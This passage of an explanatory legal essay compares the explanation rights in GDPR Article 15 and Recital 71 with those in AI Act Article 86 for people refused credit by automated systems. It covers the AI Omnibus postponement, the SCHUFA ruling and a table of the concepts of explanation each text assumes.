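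It is unclear whether anyone could use Article 86 in December 2026. The AI Omnibus, a recent amending law, postponed the obligations for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules take effect.

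Each text assumes a different concept of explanation:

| Text | What it entitles people to | Concept of explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Recital 71 (not binding) | An explanation of the decision reached | An answer to "why this decision?", of no particular kind |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as the Court reads it | The procedure and principles applied to their data | How the result came about, possibly with what would have changed it, as in Woodward's account |
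| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | A selective account of the whole decision, including what people did |

*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that such rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match. This is a serious problem if an applicant wants to know why a network produced its result, but much less of one if she wants to know which records the bank used. From Vredenburgh's point of view, a bigger gap is that none of the three clearly requires the bank to justify its rule. People can use these rights to challenge how the bank applied the rule to them, but they get little help in arguing for a different rule.

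Article 15 also ties the information about logic to decisions made solely by automated means. The Court had already interpreted this broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In Mondaq's summary, an agency's score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But if a bank officer treats the score as one consideration among several, the bank may not have to explain how the model works. Article 86 has no such limit, so it will matter a good deal to people like our applicant when it takes effect. Until then, the GDPR's ordinary rights let her get a copy of her data and have errors corrected, which may be all she needs to remove a stranger's missed payment.
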